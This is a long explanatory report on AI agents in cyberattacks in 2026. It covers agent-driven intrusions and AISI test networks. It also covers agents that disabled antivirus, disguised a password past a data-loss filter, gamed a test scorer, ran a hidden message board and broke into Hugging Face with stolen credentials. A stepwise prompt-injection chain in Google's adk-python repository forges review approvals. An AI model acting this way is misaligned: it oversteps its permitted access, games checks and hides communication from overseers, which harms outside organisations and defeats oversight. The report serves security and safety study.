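Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, says a person at a keyboard issues dozens of commands an hour, while an agent issues about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. He adds that the agents use known techniques. These rates don't measure how much sooner an agent reaches its target, since many of its commands may achieve nothing.

In July, Amazon recorded an agent's complete attack on a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract intruders. The attack took 12 minutes and 42 seconds and produced 94 logged events with no syntax errors. The agent could respond in under half a second, too fast for a person to have read each result. But a honeypot should be easy to break into, so the total time is weak evidence of how long an attack on a real company's network would take.

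In September, Unit 42 described a ransomware attack in which agents used more than 50 known techniques to get through a company's layers of defence. The intrusion took less than 10 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026). Unit 42's investigators estimate in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* that the same work would normally take several teams of human testers about two weeks, but nobody attacked the same network by hand for comparison. The attacker told the investigators about the agents while negotiating the ransom, and had reason to exaggerate.

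CrowdStrike's staff had already recorded three times as many intrusions involving agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, according to the company's October study. Some of the rise may come from investigators learning what to look for. If the count is roughly right, agents could affect the 2026 averages more than they affected those for 2025.

### A test network with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where it can run the same intrusion many times under controlled conditions. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, including stealing credentials and moving laterally. It has ordinary security-testing tools, and its goal is to take sensitive data from a protected database, according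 to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

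With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could be chance, but the rise in average steps is harder to explain that way. By July, the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which averaged 17 steps. TechInformed reports that it completed the network once in 10 attempts. Moonshot later published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer's monitoring.

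An agent that succeeds in only one attempt in ten is still useful to an attacker who can afford to keep trying. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give about a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run, the limit in these tests, at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

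On a real network, though, any of the nine failures might expose the attacker. The Last Ones has no active defenders, lacks the usual defensive tools, and doesn't penalize agents for setting off alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone gives it access, but says it can't tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

The tests also don't measure speed directly. AISI plots progress against tokens, not minutes, so the results show that agents can do 20 hours of expert work, but not how quickly. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some of the recorded progress may not reflect the skills AISI meant to test.

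### False findings and noise

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise on a defended system, AISI's own cloud platform. AISI used a staging copy with the same detection systems as the live platform but no real data. It gave agents an ordinary researcher's access and asked them to reach things that a researcher shouldn't see.

One model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user move laterally and read other people's data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

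A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume other accounts' credentials. AISI gives no times for the alerts, so it is unclear whether a defender could have acted before the agents reached the data.

The agents also reported many problems that weren't serious. Having a coding agent read the source code produced the most of these. An experienced engineer found that many of its "high" and "critical" findings were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit. This method needed the least work to set up but took the most human time, because people had to sort the findings. Attackers have a similar problem. AI-generated code contributed to a rise in published exploits in 2025, but much of it didn't work, according to the security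 company VulnCheck.

False leads raise r in the model, but they would have to be very common to cancel the gain from speed. If the agents in the earlier example had to try 60 routes at each hop instead of 12, four hops would take an hour instead of 12 minutes, still far less than the person's eight hours. But the agents would make 240 attempts, and that noise is probably a greater weakness for the attacker than the delay, provided that somebody is watching and can tell the attacker's agents from the company's own.

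### What the victim's agents add

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a test in which Mandiant got a company's own AI assistant to do much of an intruder's work. The assistant managed the company's code repositories and the systems that build and release its software. The testers convinced it that it was taking part in an authorised security test, much as GTG-1002's operators had done with Claude. They gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository that they controlled, and it copied sensitive internal code there. The transfer was allowed because GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites. The testers did not have to find the repositories or break into them, which lowered h in the model and meant that their own typing speed hardly mattered.

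Coding tools offer a similar shortcut because they run on developers' computers, which hold source code, open login sessions and cloud credentials, and sometimes connect to live systems with customer data. According to Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were available in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 and may have affected up to 5,000 users. The code tried to install a backdoor on each machine, which could have given an intruder the same access as the developer.

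A criminal group called TeamPCP had been attacking developers' tools since at least March. It tampered with releases of a component for Trivy, a popular security scanner. Any organisation whose automated builds fetched those releases ran credential-stealing malware on its own systems. SiliconANGLE reports that the group's malware spreads by itself, using stolen credentials to publish infected versions of more packages. On one day in May, the group compromised more than 300 packages. TeamPCP also attacked LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models. Researchers at Wiz found that in each case the group used the stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems.

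TeamPCP's speed doesn't prove that agents carried out its attacks, because anyone with a valid credential can log in within hours and an ordinary program can republish packages. Mandiant does report that the group stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against victims' coding assistants and AI-based security scanners. But nobody has measured how much more time these methods saved than any stolen password would have.

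Intruders can also move quickly without AI by taking over a single sign-on account, which opens many services with one login. A group that CrowdStrike calls Snarky Spider targets these accounts by tricking people over the phone, and in 2026 it went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. An agent with tokens for many systems gives an intruder a similar advantage, but companies can have many such agents, and their behaviour is harder to predict than an employee's.

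This unpredictability affects D, the time defenders have to beat. CrowdStrike (2026) found in a threat-hunting report that AI agents' activity now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as manual activity does, which the company says makes it harder to tell an attack from an agent's expected work. Looking only for fast activity would not solve the problem. In a case from Mandiant's 2026 report, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 costly calls to other software in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

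That agent made at least four calls a second, roughly ten times the rate Meyers gives for commands from an attacker's agents, though calls and commands aren't directly comparable. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the attackers Meyers describes would probably also go off for a faulty accounting agent, and investigators would have to find out which had triggered it.

### Defenders who automate

CrowdStrike used to advise companies to detect an intruder within one minute, investigate within 10 and remove the intruder within 60. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, so an intruder has usually reached a second system before a company following this rule removes them. Meyers now calls the rule "kind of dead", and CrowdStrike's executives are still debating what should replace breakout time as a metric.

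Defenders can also use agents. ReliaQuest says its customers contain an intrusion in four minutes on average with agents, compared with 16 hours by hand. These figures again come from the company's own cases, and it sells the automation. Responses to simple intrusions may also be easier to automate, in which case the two averages cover different kinds of incident. If defenders in the invented example detected the intrusion immediately and contained it in four minutes, the attacker's agents would complete one hop before losing access.

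Early detection isn't enough without a quick response. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown flaws to take over the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer organisation, and left the rest of the attack to AI agents. The institute took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to begin responding and another nine hours to contain it. An intruder working by hand would also have had more than a day, so the agents' speed may have made little difference to the outcome. The volunteers had to assemble in person, which a company with a permanent security team would not need to do.

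Automatically shutting off the accounting agent's account would have been right, even though nobody had attacked the agent. But a system that cuts off every agent behaving oddly will sometimes stop one that is doing useful work, and a company that depends on its agents may then make the system less strict.

Defenders have more time before an intrusion than during one. AISI's two-week cloud exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens, and its engineers fixed the five-step attack chain the agents had found, so a later attacker would have had to find another route. AISI could also ask engineers who knew the system which of the reported flaws were real, while an attacker would have to work that out without their help.

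## Agents that break rules together without an attacker, March to November 2026

In most of the intrusions described so far, a person chose the victim. In 2026, researchers and AI companies also documented agents that broke into systems nobody had told them to attack, usually because an access rule blocked them or their task was impossible. Several of these cases involved groups of agents, which raises the question of whether agents lead each other to break rules they would follow on their own. The 2025 experiments on trust between agents don't answer this question, because in most of them an attacker wrote the command that one agent passed to another.

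### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, built a network for a fictional company called MegaCorp and gave agents ordinary office jobs there. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes three of these jobs.

In the first, a user asked who the next chief executive would be and when the current one would leave. The answer was in a restricted report on the company's wiki. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which had an ordinary wiki account, a shell and internet access. The wiki denied the analyst access, and the analyst reported this to the lead agent. The lead agent rejected the answer and demanded that the analyst look for vulnerabilities. In one run it also made up an emergency and claimed that the board of directors was furious. The analyst then read the wiki's source code, found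 a secret key that a programmer had left there, used it to gain administrator access and fetched the report.

No outsider had planted any text, and neither agent's instructions mentioned security. But the lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and an order to have its analysts "creatively work around any obstacles". The wiki's error page pointed to the source code and a list of past vulnerabilities. Irregular counts the lead agent's instructions and the error page among the causes, along with the analyst's unrestricted shell and the loop in which one agent kept rejecting the other's failures.

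The wording matters because an instruction to work around any obstacle literally includes access rules. The experiment shows that agents may hack an internal system when they are told to succeed no matter what. It is much weaker evidence about agents with neutral instructions. Irregular argues that developers commonly write prompts like these because they help agents finish more tasks. If so, the result is relevant to many companies. But Irregular reports no runs with a milder prompt, or with one agent instead of two, so it is unclear how much the wording or the second agent contributed.

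The other two jobs involved a malicious user, although Irregular says in its shorter account that there was no adversarial prompting. In one job, the user asked a backup agent to download a file containing malware, and the server's antivirus software blocked the download. The agent was likely to stop there, but in one run it found an administrator's password in a script, switched off the antivirus software and downloaded the file.

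In the last job, the user asked an author agent and a reviewer agent to publish a social media post containing a password, and claimed that management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs. In other runs, the author agent persuaded the reviewer that the decision was for someone more senior to make. A data-loss filter, which scans outgoing text for secrets, then blocked the post, and the agents disguised the password until the filter let it through.

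Irregular says agents did such things in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but gives no figures. It also mentions two real cases outside the experiment. In one, from February 2026, a coding agent got around a password prompt to stop a web server. Irregular's source for that case is a Reddit post.

### A message board at OpenAI

In a far larger case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published a technical report on it in August. METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' written reasoning.

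The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and asks it to exploit only that vulnerability. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a flag, a piece of data that the program protects. Some tasks are impossible because the vulnerability doesn't lead to the flag. The test's designers estimate that these make up roughly 30% to 40% of the total. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model.

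About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure the full extent of their abilities. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet, but they got around both restrictions through an internal service that supplied software packages.

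Agents had been using this service to leave each other notes since May. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking for a copy. Other agents found notes like this one the next day and began writing their own. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to a board of these messages, but the team on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

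Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. It says its incident response leaders did not realize how important the messages were at the time.

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas on the board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board.

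### What passed between the agents

METR sorted most of the traffic by content, using automatic rules.

| Content | Number, 7 to 13 July |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

On the first evening, many of the messages were requests for help. Most later messages described ways to cheat. Agents also posted working credentials and software tools that any other agent could use.

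Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so any of them could then have passed by submitting the right one. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to get past this check.

On 9 July, a second agent took over PHASEONE10841's notes. It had the same task and a much larger budget. It began assigning work to other agents, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents also adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared tools, with uneven results. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed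 about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

Some messages asked agents to give up their own chance of passing. Testing certain ideas could crash an agent's machine or end its run, so coordinators looked for agents with little budget left. One agent volunteered for an experiment that might cause a crash, and its transcript ends soon afterwards. Another wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay, and a third agent pressed it to keep its promise. METR couldn't confirm whether the second agent kept it.

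These messages worked much like prompt injections, because an agent found text in a shared place and acted on it. But the senders weren't pretending to be anyone else, and they had the same goal as the readers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the models' training in teamwork might explain why they took on work from strangers. METR didn't investigate this, but OpenAI's own review also suggests that training played a part. Agents had occasionally used improvised channels to exchange information during training, and the training had reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The research model's training had also overlapped with the period when the earlier board existed. The agents in July were therefore repeating a habit at least as much as they were inventing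 something new.

On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. As with signed messages between companies' agents, a signature could confirm who gave an order but not whether anyone should carry it out. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

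### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they thought it might host records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to expose internal files. A second agent reproduced the result and posted the method. Hundreds of agents then left their other projects, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. In total, about 700 agents joined. That afternoon, one of them got a Hugging Face server to run its commands, and the agents began moving to other systems on the network.

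According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one server process to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 server processes and copied four private code repositories. In the earlier model of speed, hundreds of agents sharing their results made *k*, the number of simultaneous attempts, very large.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the test shut them down. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

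On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It made the connection after an alert about the agents' activity on its own systems, and announced it the next day.

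Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. That may describe much of what he saw, but METR also found an agent that tried to deceive Hugging Face. It used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless.

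### Why the agents joined in

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons they gave. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
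| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent one main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. The two accounts overlap, since most agents gave both reasons and METR found the two hard to tell apart. The difference still matters for prevention, because keeping the answers off the internet would not have stopped an agent that wanted to understand the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped in either case, because 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

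The labels are uncertain because METR didn't have time to check them carefully and because they were assigned by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. METR's team had six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

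The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one noted. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The group also sometimes restrained its members. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for a private dataset, but worried that this might count as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access) and asked the board for consent. The agents did not pursue the idea.

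Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Peer pressure may have drawn them in, but there are other possible explanations. The agents were already on an unauthorised board, where most of the traffic was about cheating. Nearly all ran on the same model and many were stuck on the same kind of problem, so they might have made the same choice separately. Participation also jumped just after one agent had shown that the attack worked, which would have made it more attractive even to an agent that didn't care what the others were doing.

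Through the board, credentials found by one agent became available to hundreds of others. Agents could also learn from experiments that ended the run of the agent that tried them, which a lone agent could not do. It is less clear whether the board made agents more willing to break rules, because OpenAI didn't run the same test without the board.

Their instructions probably mattered as well. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the harness and instructions from OpenAI's coding product, the rate was less than 1% of the rate with the simpler research instructions. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. They fit with Irregular's experiment, where the instructions encouraged such behavior, but OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research models.

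### Similar cases at Anthropic and AISI

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In one case, a malicious software package written by its Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems. Unlike an attack on a server the agent has picked, a published package runs wherever someone installs it, so neither the agent nor the people running the test can know in advance whose systems it will reach.

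AISI also reported on agents that exceeded their instructions in its cyber tests. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so about one run in 12 was affected, with an average of about two actions in each. This rate is more informative than Irregular's "meaningful fraction" because it takes into account the runs in which nothing went wrong. It can't be applied to ordinary office work, though, because agents in a cyber test have already been asked to attack something and can break the rules just by going beyond the permitted target.

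Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said the incidents involving AISI and Irregular were unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. None of these counts measures how often an agent would have followed the rules if it had been working alone.

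### Experiments on group pressure

Answering that question requires an experiment in which some agents see other agents misbehave and the rest don't. Studies of whether models go along with a majority are similar, but accepting a wrong answer is not the same as breaking a rule.

*Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, an online post, summarises a study from Waterloo with 22,500 trials. The researchers gave models problems with checkable answers and told them that other named AI models had already agreed on a wrong answer. This agreement was invented, but two imaginary peers were enough to make models submit the wrong answer after working out the right one in their notes. The post is a second-hand account, and giving a wrong answer is less serious than leaking a password. But if models also follow imaginary peers in breaking rules, one false line in a shared log about what other agents have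 done could have much the same effect as a group of real agents breaking them.

Irregular's reviewer agent received a more serious request, to publish a password. The agents refused in most runs, but in some the reviewer gave in to the author's arguments. Those arguments may not have been the only reason, because the reviewer's instructions also told it to accept the author's posts without much criticism. Irregular reports no runs in which the reviewer received the same request without those arguments.

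### The limits of scripted peers

The imaginary models in the Waterloo study are an extreme form of scripted peers, whose contributions researchers write in advance. Scripting lets researchers show every agent the same behaviour and change one thing at a time, which nobody could do on OpenAI's message board. But if every scripted peer must support a violation, none can change its mind when the agent under test objects. On OpenAI's board, an agent's doubts about emailing a researcher reached other agents, and the email was never sent. Tests with scripted peers may therefore overstate how often real groups break rules.

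Scripted exchanges may also understate the problem. Real agents can answer an objection, offer a working password or hand over a tool that makes the violation easy. The agents on OpenAI's board did all of these things over several days, while a scripted exchange may contain only a few messages. An agent may also respond differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

Group size is another difference. PsyPost describes a study of how agents reach agreement, in which most models were less influenced by the majority as groups grew. The strongest models, however, could stay coordinated in groups of more than a thousand. A result with two imaginary peers could therefore be too high or too low for a board with 1,200 agents, depending on the model. Agents can also agree on an arbitrary choice more easily than on breaking a rule, because no instruction forbids the choice.

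## One agent used to command another in real systems, June to October 2026

On OpenAI's message board, agents gave each other orders with no outsider involved. In June 2026, Dan Lisichkin of the security company Pillar Security told Google that an outsider could deliberately cause something similar by getting one agent in a public Google code repository to start a more powerful one. He published the details on 3 August in *I'll Just Call You* (2026). In October, news reports described related attacks on other organisations' systems under a new name, protocol pivoting.

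### Google's repository and its agents

The repository, adk-python, contains the code for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source kit for building agents. Users have downloaded ADK more than 90 million times, according to Xakep's *Исследователи вынудили ИИ-агента Google атаковать собственный репозиторий* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, such as a bug report, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. A maintainer decides whether to merge the change. An attacker who got malicious code merged might reach everyone who installed the next release.

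Google used agents for some of the routine work. They ran in workflows, which are scripts that GitHub starts on a temporary machine when something happens in the repository. One agent sorted incoming pull requests, and its tools only let it read, label and comment on them. It commented as adk-bot, an ordinary user account. Google had made this account a collaborator, a role for people the owners trust to work on the repository. The agent used a personal access token for that account.

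Another agent, which ran on Google's Gemini, worked for the maintainers. They started it by writing a comment that began with its name, followed by a request. A workflow passed the request on only if the commenter was a member, a collaborator or someone of similar standing.

Lisichkin noticed that adk-bot, as a collaborator, would pass this check. He only had to get the sorting agent to post the right comment.

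### From a stranger's pull request to a trusted command

The attack takes five steps. At each one, either a check passed or no rule stood in the way.

| Step | Why it went through | What no check covered |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens a pull request with instructions in its description | Anyone may open one | Whether the text is aimed at an agent |
| The sorting agent writes the comment the stranger wants | Commenting is part of its job | Whether the comment will start another agent |
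| GitHub publishes the comment as adk-bot | The token is valid | Who decided what the comment says |
| The workflow starts the Gemini agent | adk-bot is a collaborator | Whether any trusted person wanted this |
| The Gemini agent runs a program that reads the job's access token | Its settings don't restrict its built-in tools | Whether the request needs those tools |

The attack depends on the fourth step, in which the workflow correctly identified the account behind the comment and treated this as proof that a trusted person had made the request. ServiceNow's assistant failed in a similar way in 2025, when it followed instructions written by a low-privileged user but checked an administrator's permissions.

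The danger came from two settings in different places, the role of the bot's account and the list of roles that could start the Gemini agent. Each part looks reasonable by itself. An agent that only labels and comments on pull requests seems safe to expose to strangers. A security reviewer would ask for a stronger agent to be restricted to trusted accounts, and the Gemini agent's token couldn't change any code. Someone reviewing the sorting agent might have had no reason to look at the Gemini workflow.

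Lisichkin tested the idea in a copy of Google's setup, with one of his own accounts in place of adk-bot. The sorting agent at first ignored his text. He attributes this to its instructions to follow the project's contribution guidelines. He then presented the comment as a normal step in handling a contribution, and the agent posted it. The narrow instructions therefore offered some resistance, but the attacker could also infer from them what a convincing request should look like. Lisichkin gives no success rate.

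The Gemini agent replied with a list of its tools, which to his surprise included a shell. Google had apparently meant the agent to work only through GitHub's MCP server. A model can list tools it doesn't have, so he checked the settings again and found that they didn't restrict the built-in tools. With the shell, an attacker could run code on the temporary machine and steal the token.

### How to forge an approval

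GitHub had issued this token for a single job, and it allowed changes to issues and pull requests but not to code. Its holder could edit other people's comments, submit reviews as GitHub's automation account, dismiss reviews and change labels. Lisichkin at first thought the token was of little use, but these permissions are enough to forge the record maintainers check when deciding whether to merge a change.

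In the scenario he sent to Google, the attacker first makes honest contributions to earn trust. He then opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code, and waits until a member of the project has looked it over and asked a colleague to review it. He then opens a second pull request containing instructions for the agents, which use the token to alter the first one. The colleague now sees a thread that falsely shows a trusted person asking Gemini to check the code and Gemini approving it, with a label marking the approval.

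A maintainer would still have to merge the change by hand, so the attack depended on deceiving someone. Google doesn't pay for supply-chain attacks of that kind, and its reward panel gave Lisichkin credit but no money. Google also told him that other internal processes would have stopped the attack unless the attacker deceived more people. It strengthened the repository's protections anyway.

Google's rule is a sensible way to set prices, because almost any flaw becomes serious if an employee can be persuaded to help. In this case, though, the maintainer's judgement was the remaining safeguard, and the attack forged the evidence the maintainer would have used. Nobody tested whether a real maintainer would have believed the forged thread. A careful maintainer would have read the code, but one with many pull requests to review might have trusted the approval.

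### The second path

At about the time of the first report, Google added new automation to the same repository, with the same weakness and more valuable credentials. One agent analysed each new issue and posted its findings as adk-bot. A second agent wrote code to fix an issue and opened a pull request, but only after an owner, member or collaborator posted a short command. An outsider could open an issue with text that led the first agent to post that command, which would start the second agent because adk-bot was still a collaborator.

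Google had limited the fixing agent's shell to two programs, Git and the GitHub command-line tool. The limit didn't cover the agent's file-writing tools, and Git can start other programs, so an outsider could still run their own code. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) confirmed both points from the documentation. An attacker might not have needed to run their own code, because the two permitted programs already carried the bot's token and could act on GitHub as adk-bot.

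Code running on that machine could read three credentials:

| Credential | Use | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| adk-bot's personal access token | Acting as adk-bot on GitHub | Not public |
| Google API key | The coding agent's access to Google's services | Not public |
| Google Cloud service-account key | Logging in to a Google Cloud project | Access includes Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub |

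The largest unknown is how much damage someone could do with the bot's token. The workflow file declared write access to the code, but that setting applies only to the token GitHub generates for each job, and this job used adk-bot's token instead. Lisichkin thinks adk-bot's token was an older type with broad permissions, but he acknowledges that it might have covered only public repositories, and that nobody outside Google can tell whether it could have been used to change the main version of the code. He is less careful in his timeline, where he describes the token as still "broadly scoped" in early July.

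Google also assessed the impact as reduced because code on GitHub went through an internal import and a review before it reached Google's codebase. An attacker with full control of the public repository would still have had to get past those steps. When Lisichkin published, Google had not yet decided whether to pay for the second report.

Lisichkin reported the second path on 5 June and sent a video of it on 8 June. Google's patch, dated 9 June, deleted the two workflows and a third that analysed pull requests. Google explained in the patch note that the workflows had processed untrusted text while holding broad credentials. Pillar confirmed on 2 July that the files were gone. The automation was already working on 4 June, when adk-bot opened a pull request, so the exposure lasted between five days and about a month. The flaw was in how Google ran its repository, so people who had installed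 the ADK package didn't need to do anything.

The video shows the bot's token arriving at a server the researcher controlled. The Hacker News asked Pillar where the demonstration took place and which credentials it reached, but had received no answer when it published. The video is therefore not proof that Pillar held Google's real token.

The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the case, under the title *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, as an incident rather than a hazard. The explanation, written by a language model, is that the harm was "not merely potential". Hazard seems the better label, since nobody is known to have been harmed.

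### Pillar's claim to be first

Pillar calls its finding "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. Pillar sells security for AI systems and benefits from being first, so the claim is worth checking.

The obvious earlier candidate is AppOmni's ticket attack on ServiceNow's assistant, in which one agent recruited a stronger one. It became public in November 2025. The attack ran in a test environment, but Pillar's first demonstration also ran in a copy. AppOmni was first by about seven months if such demonstrations count. Pillar hasn't shown that it carried out an attack on the live system, which a stricter definition would require.

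Part of the attack did work on the live repository. Before Lisichkin's report, another researcher opened a pull request that made the real sorting agent post a harmless marker of his choosing, so an outsider could dictate at least some of adk-bot's words in production. The evidence for the other half, in which such a comment starts the privileged agent, comes from the copy and from a reading of Google's public workflow files. This is good evidence that the attack would have worked, and better than the evidence from Unit 42's attack on Amazon's sample application, which no company depended on.

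On 13 July, *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported other researchers' finding that a single edit permission was enough to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in its project. This attack requires a permission inside the project, whereas anyone with a GitHub account could carry out the attack on adk-python.

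Five days before Pillar published, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reported that Elad Meged of Novee Security had attacked agents in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using configurations the companies ship or recommend. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets through a pull request. Google's Gemini command-line tool failed to enforce a restriction its operator had set, and the resulting advisory has the maximum severity score of 10. With OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could leave files that the next stage treated as trusted. The Codex flaw comes close to one agent commanding another through a shared folder, although most of Meged's findings concern a single agent and the harness around it.

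The adk-python case may be the first public account of a company's own working automation in which any stranger could use a public agent to start a privileged one. This is hard to confirm because nobody keeps a complete list of such findings.

Meged also argues that programmes that pay per bug encourage companies to consider a matter closed while the design is still weak. Anthropic rewarded him over several rounds and closed each hole he found, and he learned from each fix where to look next. His argument bears on Google's refusal to pay, because such programmes are poorly suited to attacks like Lisichkin's, in which no single component has to contain a bug.

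### Protocol pivoting

In adk-python, a GitHub comment connected the two agents. Companies increasingly connect their agents through dedicated protocols, chiefly MCP for tools and A2A for delegation. In the May 2026 preprint *Protocol Pivoting*, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. He defines protocol pivoting as a multi-step attack in which the attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between it and another, and gains abilities that only the second protocol offers.

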